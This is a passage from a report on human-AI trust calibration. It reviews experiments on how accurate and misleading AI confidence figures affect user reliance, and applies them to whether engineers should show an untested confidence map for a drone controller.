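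The false introductions barely changed how much people used the automation, but a 10-point error in the photograph experiment changed behaviour considerably. One likely reason is that Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave a single figure at the start, which participants could replace with their own experience, while the photograph AI showed a new figure with every answer and its participants never saw the outcomes. A confidence map is more like the photograph experiment if the operator consults it for every leg.

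### Time pressure and workload

An operator with other work to do is less likely to notice that a map is wrong. Suppose she is also supervising a second drone and notices only one in three of the first drone's failures. The chance that she notices at least two failures in the first three ravine legs then falls from 65% to about 10%.

The experiments on misstated confidence provide little evidence on how pressure changes its effects. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave every participant two tasks at once, but they varied the introduction participants received, not the workload. The early test of icing displays, in which wrong information did harm, comes closer to real pressure because pilots had to diagnose a stall while flying. But it didn't vary the pressure either, so it can't show how much of the harm came from haste.

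### Describing where the AI is strong and weak

Designers can tell people how the AI has done on similar cases instead of giving a confidence figure. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 participants, who predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000. The researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on the AI's past successes and failures. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the group that the person they were judging belonged to. This is much like a confidence map, with groups of people in place of cells.

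There were 10 practice tasks and 40 scored ones, with feedback after each. The AI was right on 80% of them.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and the gain was about two questions in 40. The researchers tested the unaided group separately, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those among the other four groups. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy in advance made little difference, as one would expect of a single figure.

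Behzad and colleagues deliberately made some of the information misleading. Of the AI's eight wrong answers, four came with low figures and four with high ones. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw either kind of figure were less likely to accept the wrong answers with low figures and more likely to accept those with high figures. Misleading figures therefore did harm despite constant feedback, in the same session in which accurate figures helped.

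The researchers suggest that showing participants the AI's accuracy on similar cases calibrated their trust slightly better than showing its confidence did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the AI's errors. Participants saw the AI's strengths and weaknesses with each case rather than beforehand, so the study supports a display that people can consult while deciding more than a briefing they have to remember.

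### Should engineers show an untested map?

The case for withholding a poorly tested map is that people will probably believe it. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to know what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, and engineers who haven't tested a map don't know what its values mean. The photograph experiment suggests that users are unlikely to spot the errors and that a warning may do as much harm as good. The experiment can't show whether wrong confidence figures are worse than none, because it had no group that saw the AI's answers without them, but in the icing test a wrong display was worse than no display.

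But withholding the map also withholds the accurate information in it. People in the income experiment benefited from seeing confidence figures even though the figures were misleading for half of the AI's errors. Li and colleagues consider hiding a miscalibrated AI's confidence but object that users would lose the benefits of seeing its uncertainty. They prefer to tell users about the miscalibration and then work to restore trust in the AI's answers.

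Hedging can help people reject wrong advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where people received AI advice on moves in a game, hedged advice reduced their acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points compared with one of the unhedged versions, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

A confidence label can also make people hesitate when they should act. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) asked 296 people to play the operator of an electricity grid in a wildfire-prone area. They saw a wind speed forecast and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 miles per hour. Under the bonus rules, cutting the power was the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. Some forecasts included a note that the forecasters had low confidence in them.

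With that note, people were more likely to cut the power when the chance was 25%, and less likely to cut it when the chance was 50% or 75%. Cutting the power at 25% lost an average of 2 cents compared with the better choice, while leaving it on at 75% lost 8. On a confidence map, a "poorly tested" label on a ravine cell marked 40% might likewise make an operator less willing to take over there. In two further experiments, several visual markings had much the same effect as text, so changing the marking is unlikely to solve the problem.

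Labels may also make people less confident without improving their choices. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users were less confident in their decisions when the software showed how uncertain its forecasts were, and adding the forecasts' past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed, so the drop alone is not a reason to hide the uncertainty.

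How much an untested map can help or harm depends on what the operator can already see. In the table below, an operator without a map takes over in the ravine. In the first row, the controller is weak in the ravine, and the wrong map shows 95% everywhere. In the second, the controller is weak in 20 pasture cells where the grass causes camera errors and good everywhere else, and the wrong map marks the wrong 20 pasture cells. The last two columns show what happens if engineers display only the map's warnings and the operator adds those cells to the ones she would have flown herself without a map.

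| Where the controller is weak | No map | Accurate map | Wrong map | Accurate warnings only | Wrong warnings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded ravine | 92 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| 20 ordinary-looking pasture cells | 81 | 92 | 81 | 89 | 78 |

The full map can only do harm in the first row and can only help in the second. Showing only the warnings gives up 3 of the 11 legs that an accurate map would gain in the second row, but it limits the worst loss to 3 legs instead of 8. This works because an untested map does the most damage when it makes a cautious operator less cautious. None of these experiments tested a warnings-only display.

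For most missions, it is therefore better to show the map's warnings but replace its untested assurances with the label "no test flights". The label should include a default action, such as "fly by hand", because the wind experiment suggests that people who are told only that confidence is low are unsure what to do. Where flying by hand is itself dangerous, even false warnings are harmful, so engineers should test the map before showing any of it.

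### From answering questions to flying

In these screen tasks, people acted on the confidence they saw and rarely detected a modest error in it without feedback. Of the findings from these tasks, this is the most likely to carry over to vehicles. Wrong information also misled the trained pilots in the icing test.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. In the photograph and income experiments, participants could reject the AI's answer with a click and use the one they had already formed. A drone operator has to notice the problem, take the controls and fly well. A crash also ends the mission, while a wrong answer in the experiments did not affect the next question.

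The dot experiment removed every clue except the stated confidence, but an operator can also see trees on a video feed and hear from colleagues that the drone failed there last week. These clues should protect her from an obviously wrong map, but less so from one that is wrong about something she can't see, such as the compass disturbance in the west valley.

Most of these experiments also shifted the AI's confidence in the same direction in every case, so participants needed to learn only one correction. But a map made with a simulator that has no trees is right over the pasture and wrong in the wooded ravine, so an operator who learns to trust it over the pasture will be unprepared for its errors in the ravine.
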